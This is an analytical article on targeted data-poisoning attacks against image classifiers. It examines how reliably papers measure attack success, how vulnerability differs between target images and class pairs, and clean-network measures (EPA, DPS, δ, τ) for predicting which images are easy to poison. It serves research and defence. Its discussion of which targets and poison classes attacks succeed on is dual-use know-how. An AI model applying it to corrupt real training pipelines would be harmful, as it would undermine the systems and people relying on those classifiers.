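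Because of this sensitivity, an attacker who learned the victim's starting weights, but not the order of its images, still couldn't predict the result for a borderline target. Experimenters also can't isolate the effect of poisons by training one clean and one poisoned network with the same seed. The poisons change the early batches, and Jordan found that changing only the first batch had about the same effect as altering one weight. The two networks would drift apart for reasons unrelated to the target, so experiments need many clean and many poisoned networks.

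Random crops and flips make the results of training more uniform, even though they add randomness. Jordan compared networks trained without them to networks trained with them on only a fifth of the data. Both groups averaged about 87.5% accuracy, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times as large without crops and flips. Huang and colleagues trained their victim networks without them by default, so the losses of those networks may be more spread out than they would be with the usual crops and flips.

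Results vary much less between repeats when the victim fine-tunes a pretrained network. Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, though this varied between tasks. Xu and colleagues trained eight victims per attack when training from scratch, but only one when using a pretrained network with every layer frozen except a new final one. They reasoned that the pretrained victim's starting weights were mostly the same every time.

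### Why new poisons work about as well as old ones

If training is so sensitive to small changes, poisons that depend on the details of one training run should fail on the next. MetaPoison avoids this by averaging over many surrogate networks and restarting them from new random weights.

About one of the 24 surrogates restarts in each of the 60 rounds, so the attack crafts the poisons using surrogates trained from roughly 80 sets of starting weights. It adjusts the pixels using 1,440 measurements of the adversarial loss, 24 in each round. A new seed replaces these networks with another sample of the same size and kind. The average over so many networks should change little, so the new poisons should be about as strong as the old ones, even if their pixels differ.

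Huang and colleagues found that poisons made on a single surrogate were ineffective, and that the success rate rose with the number of surrogates until it levelled off at around 24. The normal method, which gives the surrogates new starting weights, had a success rate of 60%, compared with 51% when the surrogates kept their original starting weights.

The evidence for restarting is weaker than the evidence for using many surrogates. Huang and colleagues call the gain from restarting significant, but the rates come from only 100 training runs. If each rate comes from 100 independent victims, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, and a gap of 9 points could be due to chance.

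These experiments measure how well poisons work on new victims, not whether different sets of poisons work equally well. Six sets each made on a single surrogate might also have given very consistent results, because all six might have failed. Averaging over surrogates plausibly explains the overlapping histograms, but a direct test would repeat the six-set experiment with fewer surrogates and check whether the histograms overlap less.

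Gradient matching works on new victim networks without many surrogates. In Geiping and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, a single surrogate with differentiable data augmentation gave a success rate of 91.25%, compared with 78.75% for eight surrogates. The random crops, shifts and flips presumably keep the poisons from depending on exact pixel positions, much as new starting weights keep them from depending on one network.

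Keeping only the best of eight restarts should also make repeated attacks more alike. But Geiping and colleagues made only one set of poisons for each combination of target and poison class, so their results do not show how much a second set would have differed.

Other kinds of poisoning can be much less repeatable. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) reports tests of two attacks on deep networks. One, label flipping, gives training examples wrong labels, and the other is meant to steer the victim towards particular weights. Both were highly sensitive to the batch size, the starting weights and the order of the batches. Repeated runs of the label-flipping attack gave very different error rates even with the same starting weights, batch size and share of poisons. To remove most of this randomness, the researchers had to fix the starting weights and stop dividing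 the data into batches, and an attacker normally can't make a victim do either.

### How many victims a measurement needs

The random differences between victims also limit how precisely an experiment can measure the success rate for one target. If the true rate is p and the experimenter trains n victims, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The table gives this error, in percentage points, for several experiments.

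| Victims per target and poison set | Error if the true rate is 50% | Error if the true rate is 90% | Where researchers used this number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 12 | Main MetaPoison experiments |
| 8 | 18 | 11 | Gradient matching on CIFAR-10 |
| 72 | 6 | 4 | MetaPoison training curves |
| 300 | 3 | 2 | MetaPoison stability test |

With eight victims, the measured success rate can vary only in steps of 12.5 percentage points. If a target's true rate is 50%, the measured rate will be 25% or lower, or 75% or higher, in 29% of such experiments. Two equally vulnerable targets can therefore look very different by chance.

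Eight successes in eight trials also do not show that an attack always works. A target with a true success rate of 90% has a 43% chance of producing that result, and one with a true rate of 70% has a chance of about 6%. With a single victim, as in the ImageNet tests of Geiping and colleagues, a success shows little more than that the true rate is above zero.

Eight victims are still enough to show that most targets don't have a success rate of about 50%, as the bird in the stability test did. If the true rate were 50%, only one attack in 256 would succeed against all eight victims, but Xu and colleagues found that 58.67% of their 900 gradient-matching attacks on airplanes did.

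With 300 victims per set and true rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two sets' measured rates is about 4 percentage points. A real difference of 5 points between two of the six sets of poisons could therefore easily have gone unnoticed. Halving the error would take four times as many victims, or 1,200 networks for each set.

Experimenters can learn more from the same number of victims by recording the adversarial loss as well as the label. In the normal model, a target with a mean loss of −2σ and one with a mean of −5σ would both usually give eight successes out of eight. The losses would show that the attack succeeds by a much larger margin on the second target, and might still succeed there with fewer poisons.

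## How much does success differ from one target image to another?

Huang and colleagues used MetaPoison to attack each of the first 20 airplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set, always with poisons from the frog class. They trained several victim networks for each airplane (20 according to their text, 12 according to the caption of their bar chart). The success rate varied widely from one airplane to the next, even though all 20 attacks used the same two classes. The standard error of one airplane's success rate is at most 14 percentage points with 12 victims and 11 with 20, so the victims' random seeds alone can't explain large gaps between airplanes.

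Huang and colleagues concluded that success depends more on the specific image than on the pair of classes. The airplane results show that the image matters, but it is harder to judge whether it matters more than the classes, because the evidence on classes comes from a separate experiment under different conditions.

### Ninety pairs of classes

In that experiment, Huang and colleagues ran MetaPoison on all 100 combinations of poison class and target class. In ten of these, the two classes are the same, so "success" only means that the network labelled the target correctly. The other 90 are real attacks. To keep the computation manageable, they trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10, or 5,000 images, with a poison budget of 10%, or 500 images. If the smaller set had equal numbers of each class, the poisons would be practically the whole poison class. They attacked five targets per pair and trained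 two victims for each target, so every pair's success rate comes from 10 victims.

The attack could succeed for every pair of poison and target classes. Trucks were the hardest targets and frogs the easiest. Trucks also made the weakest poisons, while cars, cats, deer, frogs and horses tied for the strongest. The two pairs favoured in earlier papers, dog poisons against birds and frog poisons against airplanes, were about average.

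The ranking of target classes is less reliable than 100 combinations might suggest, because the targets were always the first five test images of their class. The same five trucks, for example, were used with every poison class, so one unusually resistant truck could have lowered every success rate for trucks by up to 20 percentage points. The ranking of poison classes is more reliable because each poison class was tested on 45 different targets from other classes.

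Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether the fixed class pairs in earlier papers had distorted the results. Feature collision succeeded 80% of the time with frog poisons against airplanes and 92% with randomly drawn pairs. Convex Polytope succeeded 83% of the time with ship poisons against frogs and 88% with random pairs. The researchers describe success as highly dependent on the class pair, but with 100 trials per rate, the first difference is about two and a half standard errors and the second is only about one. The fixed pair gave the lower rate in both cases, so the earlier papers' choice of pairs had not inflated their success rates.

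### Nine hundred attacks on airplanes

A much larger measurement comes from Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Samples Are Equal*. That was the title of the first version, from September 2025. The revised version of September 2026 is the paper introduced earlier as *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*

One study took the first 100 airplane images in the CIFAR-10 test set and attacked each one nine times with gradient matching, using a different poison class each time. For each of the 900 attacks, it trained eight ResNet-18 victim networks from scratch. The average success rate was 78.94%.

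The last column of the table shows the expected results, calculated by assuming that all 900 attacks had the same 78.94% chance of success and that their outcomes differed only by luck in training.

| Victims that gave the wanted label | Share of attacks | Expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 | 58.67% | 15% |
| 4 to 7 | 23.89% | 84% |
| 3 or fewer | 17.44% | 1% |

If the attacks differed only by luck, most would be in the middle row, but more than three quarters were at the extremes. So fewer than a quarter of the attacks can have had a success rate close to the 79% average.

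Some of the attacks that always worked may not have needed any poisons, because a clean network already mislabels a few airplanes. This can't explain much of the pattern, though. If clean networks mislabelled 10 of the 100 airplanes, each with one particular wrong label, only 10 of the 900 attacks would succeed without poisons.

The problem is bigger in a second experiment, in which Xu and colleagues attacked 100 images from every class and trained 72,000 victim networks. Half of the images were the ones in their class that clean networks classify most reliably, and half were the ones they classify least reliably. For one part of the analysis, Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and poison class because clean training already produced the wanted label. They must have used the predictions of several clean networks, because a single network gives each image only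 one label and could have ruled out at most 1,000 combinations.

Among the airplanes in this experiment, gradient matching succeeded 47.28% of the time on the reliably classified half and 93.83% on the other half.

### The same image with a different poison class

Xu and colleagues report average attack success rates of 22.22%, 90.28% and 98.61% for three target images of cars. Each average covers nine poison classes with eight victims each, so the attack succeeded on 16, 65 and 71 of 72 victims.

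The first car may be less safe than it looks, because the 16 successes against it could be spread across the poison classes in different ways. The attack might work on about two victims in eight whichever class the poisons come from, or it might work every time with two of the poison classes and never with the other seven. In the second case, an attacker who only wants the car misclassified needs to find just one of those two classes.

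To see how much the poison class matters, Xu and colleagues averaged the results over the images of each target class and identified the poison classes with the lowest and highest success rates. The table shows five of the ten target classes. The number after ± is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results vary around the average.

| Target class | Weakest poison class | Strongest poison class |
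|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 57% ± 42 | 74% ± 35 |
| Bird | 60% ± 42 | 84% ± 28 |
| Ship | 67% ± 38 | 93% ± 19 |
| Truck | 80% ± 28 | 95% ± 11 |
| Cat | 92% ± 21 | 99% ± 5 |

Changing the poison class moved the average success rate by 26 points for ships but only 7 for cats. In all ten target classes, the standard deviation across target images with the weakest poison class was larger than the gap in average success between the weakest and strongest poison classes. For airplanes, the standard deviation was 42 points and the gap was 17. With an average of 57%, the standard deviation could be at most about 50 points, which would happen if every airplane were either always or never misclassified, so the airplanes came close to that pattern.

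This comparison, which tests images and poison classes under the same conditions, supports Huang and colleagues' view that the image matters more than the classes. But it is biased in two ways. Selecting the most and least reliably classified images makes the spread between images larger than it would be in a random sample. Averaging over 100 images also hides some of the effect of the poison class, because the class that works best against one airplane may work badly against another.

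The two studies differ on which class is hardest to attack. Xu and colleagues found airplanes harder to attack than trucks: even the strongest poison class did worse against airplanes (74%) than the weakest did against trucks (80%). Huang and colleagues found trucks the hardest, but they used a different attack, a different network and a much smaller training set, and their result is based on five trucks.

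Xu and colleagues also changed the poison class on TinyImageNet, with a budget of 0.05%. For one small group of targets from a single class, gradient matching succeeded in 25% of runs with one poison class and in 53% with another.

The poison class is usually also the attacker's intended wrong label, so these comparisons change both at once. In another version of MetaPoison, Huang and colleagues kept the source of the poisons the same and changed only the label. They poisoned 1% of the training set in each of the ten classes and tried to get birds classified as each of the nine wrong labels in turn. The intended label was the most common prediction for most of the nine labels but not all, and on average it made up 40–50% of predictions. Some wrong labels are apparently harder to produce than others even when the poisons come from every class.

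### Ten cases in *Witches' Brew*

Geiping and colleagues knew that success was volatile, and noted that testing every combination of target and poison class is infeasible on all but the simplest data sets. They therefore tested ten random cases, with eight victim networks per case on CIFAR-10 and one per case on ImageNet.

They also guarded against tuning the attack to the targets used in the evaluation. On CIFAR-10, they chose the attack's settings on one set of ten cases and used a different set, the same for every method, for the published results. They recommend that later researchers draw new cases, preferably more of them.

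Ten cases are a small and narrow sample. Three of the CIFAR-10 targets are automobiles, two are frogs and two are airplanes, and none are birds, deer, horses or ships.

The standard errors are calculated from the ten case averages, so they reflect how much the cases differed. When the victims used random crops and flips and the attacker had not prepared for them, the success rate was 32.5% with a standard error of 12.27 points. If the 80 victims had been independent tests, the standard error would have been only 5.2 points. It was more than twice that because the attack tended to have the same result on victims of the same case.

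Geiping and colleagues give success rates of 90%, 90% and 91.25% for what appear to be three runs of their standard attack on ResNet-18. These rates differ by much less than their error bars of about 4 to 6 points, presumably because each run used the same ten cases. The error bars describe how far the average might move with ten new targets, rather than with another run on the same ten.

The ImageNet experiments trained only one victim per case, so they can't separate the effect of the target from the effect of the seed. At a budget of 0.05% and ε = 8, the attack succeeded on ResNet-18 in eight cases out of ten. Perhaps eight of the targets were easy and two were nearly impossible, or perhaps every target had an 80% chance, and the results would look the same. Distinguishing the two would require training several victims on the same poisons, which takes a lot of compute on ImageNet.

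### More targets or more victims?

For someone who wants only the average, a single victim per target is actually an efficient choice. Suppose an experimenter draws T targets at random and trains m victims for each. Let p be the true success rate for one target. The variance of the measured average is

(variance of p between targets) / T + (mean of p(1 − p)) / (Tm)

The first term comes from the choice of targets and the second from randomness in training. Adding more victims per target shrinks only the second term, while adding more targets shrinks both. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) derives the same formula for tests of language models, with questions in place of targets and repeated answers in place of victims.

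An invented example shows the size of the two terms. Suppose that 59% of targets have p = 1, 24% have p = 0.7 and 17% have p = 0.2. With eight victims per target, this mix would give eight successes on about 60% of targets and three or fewer on about 17%, close to what Xu and colleagues measured for their 900 attacks. The steps are:

- The average success rate is 0.59 × 1 + 0.24 × 0.7 + 0.17 × 0.2 = 0.792.
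- The mean of p² is 0.59 + 0.24 × 0.49 + 0.17 × 0.04 = 0.714, so the variance of p is 0.714 − 0.792² = 0.087.
- The mean of p(1 − p) is 0.24 × 0.21 + 0.17 × 0.16 = 0.078.

With ten targets and eight victims each, the variance is 0.087/10 + 0.078/80 = 0.0097. The standard error is the square root of that, or 9.8 percentage points. Nine tenths of the variance comes from the choice of targets.

| Targets | Victims per target | Networks trained | Standard error (points) |
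|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 8 | 80 | 9.8 |
| 10 | No limit | No limit | 9.3 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 9.1 |
| 80 | 1 | 80 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.1 |

Testing 20 targets with one victim network each gives a slightly more precise average than testing 10 targets with any number of victims. *SAGE* uses 20 trials, and the CIFAR-10 benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues uses 100.

An experimenter who trained eight victims for each of ten targets, but treated the 80 results as independent, would report a standard error of 4.5 points instead of 9.8. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers in this way. Similarly, ignoring that several questions concerned the same passage made the standard error on one reading test three times too small. *evalci*, a software library from July 2026, automates the correction for language-model tests. *evalci* (2026) describes the problem as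 a lack of convenient tools, since the statistical methods are decades old.

Training networks is not the only cost, though. Every new target also needs its own poisons. If making one set of poisons costs c times as much as training one victim, the most precise average for a fixed amount of computation comes from training about

m = √(c × mean of p(1 − p) / variance of p)

victims per target. For MetaPoison, the poisons cost nearly 9,000 epochs and a victim costs 200, so c is about 45. With the invented mix, m comes out at about 6, which is the number that Huang and colleagues used. For gradient matching, the two costs are of similar size and m is about 1. By this calculation, Geiping and colleagues could have measured their CIFAR-10 averages more precisely with more cases and fewer victims for each, although they would then have known less about how individual targets differ.

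### Reporting the hardest targets

Xu and colleagues argue that averages over random targets overstate how well attacks work in the worst case, because successes on easy targets hide failures on hard ones. They recommend ranking the test images by how reliably clean networks classify them, then reporting the success rate on the hardest few per cent.

"Worst case" here means the target images that are hardest for an attacker to get misclassified. For a defender, the worst case is the images that almost any attack can get misclassified, and Xu and colleagues advise defenders to protect those first. A low success rate on the hardest targets does not mean that a system is safe.

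The recommendation makes most sense for an attacker who can't choose the target. Geiping and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a security system to classify their own piece of luggage as safe. If that bag is a hard target, the attack's success on most other bags doesn't help this attacker.

Adding more poisons may not be enough either. Xu and colleagues attacked ten hard and ten easy CIFAR-10 images at different budgets. On the hard images, the success rate was 63.8% at a budget of 1% and 70% at 1.5%, peaked at 77.5% at 2%, and was 72.5% at 5%. On the easy images, it was 70% at a budget of only 0.1%, so the attack needed fifteen times as many poisons to reach the same rate on the hard images. With only ten images in each group, the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is too large to be due to chance in which images were picked.

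Improvements in an attack are also easier to measure on hard targets. In the invented mix, the success rate is already 100% on 59% of the targets, so a better attack can't raise it there. Raising the success rate on the hardest group from 20% to 50% would add only about 5 percentage points to the average, which would probably be too small to detect in an experiment with ten random targets.

Reporting which targets are hardest requires training more victims per target. If a researcher trains one victim per target and calls a target "hard" whenever the attack fails, about 35% of the "hard" targets in the invented mix would have a true success rate of 70%. The attack would have failed on them only by chance. With eight victims and a cut-off of three successes, that share would fall to about 8%. Ranking the images before the attack, as Xu and colleagues propose, avoids this problem but depends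 on the ranking being right, and the ranking did not work consistently in their tests on TinyImageNet.

### What an average can still show

If nothing is known about a target, the average success rate across targets is the best estimate of the attacker's chances. The average is also a good way to compare two attacks, provided both are tested on the same targets.

Miller shows that if two systems do badly on the same questions, taking the difference question by question cancels much of the variation between questions. The same applies to targets. Suppose a new attack raises the middle group in the invented mix from 70% to 90% and changes nothing else, so the average rises by 4.8 points. With eight victims per target, the standard error of the difference is 13.7 points if each attack has its own ten random targets, and 4.8 points if both attacks use the same ten.

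Even a few targets are enough to show large differences between methods. On ten shared cases, Geiping and colleagues measured success rates of 90% for gradient matching and 42.5% for MetaPoison against ResNet-18. However, if study after study reuses the same ten cases, researchers may gradually adapt their methods to those targets.

Papers on defences also report average success rates. In October 2026, *SAGE* still reported one success rate per setting, over 20 pairs of target and poison images, with no breakdown by target. Gradient matching succeeded in 75–100% of trials without a defence and in 0–5% after the defence removed suspected poisons. Twenty trials are enough to show that the defence works against most targets, but not that it works against all of them. If the attack still succeeded on 14% of targets, a test with 20 random targets would have about a 5% chance of recording no successes.

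## Can a target's vulnerability be predicted before any attack?

A defender would like to know which images are easy targets without running thousands of attacks. Xu and colleagues propose four measures to predict this. All four come from networks trained on clean data, so they don't depend on how the attacker makes the poisons.

### How often clean networks get the image right

The main measure is ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA). The defender trains M networks on clean data, each with a different random seed, for N epochs. After every epoch, the defender checks whether the network labels the target image correctly:

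EPA = (number of correct answers) / (M × N)

On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used 100 clean networks and 40 epochs, which gave 4,000 predictions per image. Among three cars, gradient matching succeeded more often on those the clean networks mislabelled more often. It succeeded 22% of the time on the car they mislabelled 5 times (EPA 0.9988), 90% on the one they mislabelled 1,290 times (EPA 0.6775) and 99% on the one they mislabelled 3,890 times (EPA 0.0275).

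The hypothesis is that an image that is easy to classify is hard to poison. This fits the view that an attack succeeds only when the adversarial loss falls below zero. If clean networks classify an image correctly by a wide margin, its loss starts high and the poisons must lower it further.

"Ergodic" refers to an idealised training process that keeps moving among similar networks, so that the average over epochs would settle at the probability that a trained network labels the image correctly. Forty epochs from random weights don't meet this ideal, because networks make many of their mistakes early on. An image that every network mislabels for the first three epochs and never again gets an EPA of 0.925. Another image can get the same EPA if the networks keep changing their answer until the end of training, although it is presumably closer to the decision boundary when training stops.

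EPA requires the correct label, which a defender may not have for new images. A variant called DPS uses the most common answer instead:

DPS = (number of answers that give the most common label) / (M × N)

DPS equals EPA when the most common label is the correct one. Xu and colleagues found that the most common label was correct for 99.55% of the CIFAR-10 test images in the top fifth by DPS, but for only 80.24% of all 10,000 test images.

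The two measures can disagree widely on images that clean networks consistently misclassify. If the networks mostly gave the third car the same wrong label, its DPS would be as high as 0.97. A defender relying on DPS would then count it among the safest images, even though it was the easiest of the three cars to attack.

### How large a step changes the label

Neither EPA nor DPS depends on which wrong label the attacker wants. The third measure, the poisoning distance δ, does. It starts from a clean network with weights θ and takes one training step on the target image t itself, with the wanted label w:

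δ = the smallest η > 0 for which weights θ − ηg give t the label w, where g = ∇ℓ(t, w; θ)

To find δ, Xu and colleagues double the step size η until the label changes, then use bisection to narrow down the value until the error is below 0.0001. They average the result over eight clean networks. In a deep network, a larger step can change the label back, so the search may miss the smallest step that changes it.

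A classifier with two classes and no hidden layers shows what δ measures. Suppose that it multiplies an image x by its weights to get a score θ·x, and answers "bird" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. A bird with score m > 0 has margin m, and the classifier gives "bird" the probability s(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The calculation has three steps:

1. The loss for the wrong label "dog" is log(1 + eᵐ), and its gradient with respect to the weights is s(m)·x.
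2. A step of size η changes the weights to θ − η·s(m)·x, which lowers the bird's score from m to m − η·s(m)·‖x‖².
3. The score reaches zero at η = m / (s(m)·‖x‖²), which is δ.

With ‖x‖² = 4, a bird with a margin of 2 has a δ of 2/(0.88 × 4) = 0.57, and a bird with a margin of 0.5 has a δ of 0.5/(0.62 × 4) = 0.20.

Despite its name, δ is a step size, not a distance. The weights move a distance of δ times the length of the gradient. This product equals m/‖x‖, which is 1 for the first bird and 0.25 for the second. The weights must move four times as far for the first bird, but its δ is only 2.8 times as large, because a confidently classified image produces a longer gradient towards the wrong label.

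δ also ignores the rest of the training data. A step that turns one bird into a "dog" might do the same to hundreds of other birds, and a real victim, which also trains on those birds, would resist it.

### How many poisons would hold the weights in place

The fourth measure, τ, again takes the clean data into account. It comes from *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023), which studies attackers who want training to produce a particular set of weights. Training can settle at those weights only if the gradient from the poisons cancels the gradient from the clean images. Each poison can cancel only a limited amount, so the attacker needs a minimum number of them.

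In the two-class example, let θₚ be the weights the attacker wants and g the average gradient of the clean images at those weights. If θₚ·g is positive, the clean images pull the weights towards zero, and the poisons have to push them outwards. For a single poison, the dot product of θₚ with its gradient is −u/(1 + eᵘ), where u is the score of the poison's own label. This is never below about −0.278, whatever the poison looks like. If θₚ·g is 0.00278, the attacker needs at least one poison for every 100 clean images.

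For c classes, Lu and colleagues derive the bound

τ = max{θₚ·g / 𝒲((c − 1)/e), 0}

where 𝒲 is Lambert's function: 𝒲(z) is the number v for which v·eᵛ = z. For two classes, 𝒲(1/e) is 0.278, as it should be.

Xu and colleagues print the argument of 𝒲 as c − 1/e, which must be a misprint for (c − 1)/e. The printed version would give 0.76 for two classes instead of 0.278. The corrected version also fits Lu and colleagues' remark that the general bound is about four times smaller than the two-class version when there are ten classes, since 𝒲(9/e) is 1.10, or four times 0.278. If the calculations used the misprinted version, every τ for CIFAR-10 is about 36% too small, but the ranking of targets would be the same because the error is a constant factor.

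Xu and colleagues set θₚ to the weights that the δ step leads to, so τ is a lower bound on the budget needed to reach those exact weights. Mislabeling the target may take fewer poisons, because many other sets of weights would also mislabel it. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) make the same point about such bounds in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*.

An experiment by Lu and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. They chose weights that lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 21.69 percentage points. Reaching those weights would take 129 poisons for every 100 clean images according to the two-class version of τ, or about 33 according to the general version. With 3 poisons per 100 clean images, too few to reach the chosen weights, they lowered the accuracy of a newly trained network by 13.73 points, most of the intended drop.

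The four measures differ in what they require. The times are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Measure | What the defender needs | Depends on the wanted label? | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | Training data and the target's correct label | No | 100 clean training runs, shared by all targets |
| DPS | Training data | No | The same runs |
| δ | A trained network | Yes | 1.3 seconds per network for all nine wrong labels |
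| τ | A trained network and its training data | Yes | 30 seconds per network for all nine wrong labels |

One gradient-matching experiment on the same network took up to 1 hour 40 minutes.

### The images at the two extremes

Xu and colleagues used EPA to pick the targets for their experiment with 72,000 victims. Gradient matching succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 airplane images with the highest EPA and 94% of the time on the 50 with the lowest.

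The gap was much smaller for cats and dogs. Clean networks classified only 82.66% of cats and 85.73% of dogs correctly, against more than 90% in every other class, and even the most reliably classified cats and dogs were easy targets. Xu and colleagues suspected that a budget of 1% was simply too generous to show a difference in these classes, and repeated the attack with fewer poisons:

| Poison budget | Success on high-EPA images | Success on low-EPA images |
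|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.75% | 96.3% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.25% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

The difference in vulnerability already existed, but it doesn't show when an attack nearly always succeeds. The ten hard and ten easy images in the later budget experiment were also chosen using EPA. Attacks on the easy images succeeded 97.5% of the time at a budget of 0.25%, a success rate that attacks on the hard images didn't reach even at 5%.

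Xu and colleagues also tested EPA on victims that fine-tune a pretrained network. They froze a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, and trained a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. For this test they calculated EPA from the network's confidence in the correct label instead of counting correct answers. Feature collision succeeded on 1.2% of high-EPA targets and 28.4% of low-EPA targets. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 49.8% of high-EPA targets and 94.7% of low-EPA targets.

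EPA values for successful and failed attacks overlapped somewhat. For Bullseye Polytope, EPA averaged 0.589 (standard deviation 0.255) for successful attacks and 0.912 (standard deviation 0.148) for failed ones, so a target with an EPA of 0.8 could easily belong to either group.

A simpler predictor from the same experiment is the probability that clean networks give the attacker's chosen label before any poisoning. It averaged 4.3% when Bullseye Polytope later succeeded and 0.1% when it failed. For feature collision, the averages were 14.2% and 1.2%. Like δ, this probability depends on the chosen label, and computing it takes only one pass of the image through a trained network.

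### Are the low-EPA images already misclassified?

Some of the successes on low-EPA images may be free, because clean networks already give the image the label the attacker wants.

Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 combinations from part of their analysis because even one of the 100 clean networks gave the image the label the attacker wanted at the end of training. They mention removing these cases only for the comparison of δ and τ. The main comparison by EPA apparently includes them, since the 72,000 victims amount to exactly eight for each of the 9,000 combinations.

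This has little effect on the main result, though. Suppose all 1,135 cases were low-EPA images, which would be a quarter of the low-EPA combinations, and the attack succeeded in all of them. If airplanes had their proportional share of these cases, the success rate on the remaining low-EPA airplanes would be about 92% instead of 94%. Even if half of the low-EPA airplane combinations were such cases, the rate on the other half would be 88%, still far above the 47% for high-EPA airplanes.

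The fine-tuning experiment more directly rules out successes that would have occurred without poisoning, because it used only targets that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training. The gap between high-EPA and low-EPA targets was still about 45 points for Bullseye Polytope.

A third comparison used airplanes that clean networks classified with great confidence, with birds as the poison class:

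| Group | Average EPA | Confidence in "airplane" | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High EPA | 0.9955 | 99.85% | 47% |
| Lower EPA | 0.9249 | 99.99% | 91% |

If anything, the finished networks were slightly more confident about the airplanes on which attacks succeeded more often. A defender who checked only the final confidence would have seen no reason to worry about either group. But during training, clean networks had mislabelled the more vulnerable airplanes in about 300 of 4,000 checks, compared with about 18 for the others. This is the best evidence that EPA contains information that a finished network's confidence does not.

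A high EPA still doesn't make an image safe. Success rates in the high-EPA group averaged 47% with a standard deviation of 37 points, so attacks must have succeeded most of the time on some of these airplane images and hardly ever on others.

### Ordinary airplanes

The comparisons by class use the top 5% and bottom 5% of the 1,000 test airplanes. Most images fall between these extremes, and a defender is more likely to care about one of them. Xu and colleagues therefore also calculated the correlation between EPA and attack success for 200 randomly chosen airplanes. It was −0.144 for gradient matching and −0.511 for Bullseye Polytope.

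Both correlations have the expected sign, but the one for gradient matching is very weak. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for, which is 2% for gradient matching and 26% for Bullseye Polytope. With 200 images, the gradient matching correlation of −0.144 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.28 to −0.01, and even a correlation of −0.28 would account for only 8% of the variation.

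The extreme groups can differ by 47 points despite the weak correlation because a random sample of 200 airplanes contains only about ten from each group. The other 180 largely determine the correlation.

The relationship is probably also far from linear. Among confidently classified airplanes, the success rate rose from 47% to 91% as EPA fell from 0.9955 to 0.9249, which leaves little room for a further rise. The second car, with an EPA of 0.6775, was no easier to attack than those airplanes. If this pattern is general, nearly all of the change in success rate occurs among images that clean networks almost never get wrong, and a linear correlation understates how strongly EPA and success are related.

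How well vulnerability can be predicted also depends on the strength of the attack. Gradient matching succeeds so often that many targets share the maximum score, as the dogs did at a 1% budget. Bullseye Polytope is usually much weaker on victims trained from scratch, which may be why EPA predicted its results better.

EPA is therefore good at picking out small groups of unusually hard and unusually easy targets, but poor at ranking the images in between. It would suit a researcher who wants to test an attack on hard targets, but would be much less useful to a hospital or bank that wants to know how vulnerable one particular image is.

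### Predicting which wrong label is easiest

Xu and colleagues intended δ and τ to separate targets with similar EPAs and to predict which wrong label is easiest to induce for a given target. Both δ and τ should be lower where the attack is easier.

The first test compared the weakest and strongest poison classes for each target class. The table shows five of the ten target classes, with τ as a percentage of the training set.

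| Target class | δ, weakest poison class | δ, strongest | τ, weakest poison class | τ, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.24% | 0.19% |
| Ship | 0.119 | 0.085 | 0.34% | 0.23% |
| Cat | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Dog | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.10% | 0.25% |
| Horse | 0.106 | 0.137 | 0.08% | 0.12% |

δ pointed the right way in eight of the ten target classes and failed for cats and horses. τ also got eight right and failed for dogs and horses. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time. The misses for cats and dogs matter less, because success rates in those classes hardly depended on the poison class. For horses, the success rate was 69% with the weakest poison class and 87% with the strongest, and both measures pointed the wrong way.

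The differences are also small compared with the spread between images. For airplanes, δ differed by 0.014 between the weakest and strongest poison classes, while its standard deviation across airplanes was 0.03 to 0.04. The standard deviations of τ were mostly larger than τ itself.

τ can't serve as a minimum budget. It averaged 0.24% for airplanes with the weakest poison class, but attacks with a budget of 1%, about four times as much, still failed 43% of the time.

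A second test compared wrong labels for the same image. Each of the 1,000 images has nine possible wrong labels, which form 36 pairs. Xu and colleagues grouped the 36,000 pairs by the difference in success rate between the two labels, and averaged the difference in δ within each group. The average difference in δ grew with the difference in success rate, but reached only about 0.02. Averaging over thousands of pairs can reveal a trend too weak to predict the outcome for any single pair.

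δ and τ did better at separating targets with similar EPAs. When Xu and colleagues sorted the images within the high-EPA group into ten tiers, and then did the same within the low-EPA group, average success varied more between tiers based on δ or τ than between tiers based on EPA. It is not surprising that EPA did badly among the high-EPA images. Most of them have values so close to 1 that a handful of mistakes in 4,000 answers decides their order.

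### TinyImageNet

The first version of the paper reported that EPA also predicted vulnerability on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Xu and colleagues took a single class and attacked the four images with the highest EPA and the four with the lowest, using two attacks and two poison classes. In all four combinations, the attacks succeeded more often on the low-EPA images. With one of the poison classes, for example, gradient matching succeeded 53% of the time on the high-EPA images and 100% of the time on the low-EPA ones.

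In the revised version, Xu and colleagues reverse this conclusion and report that both EPA and DPS are much less predictive on TinyImageNet. They suggest that clean networks' predictions are less stable during training when there are more classes and the features are less distinct.

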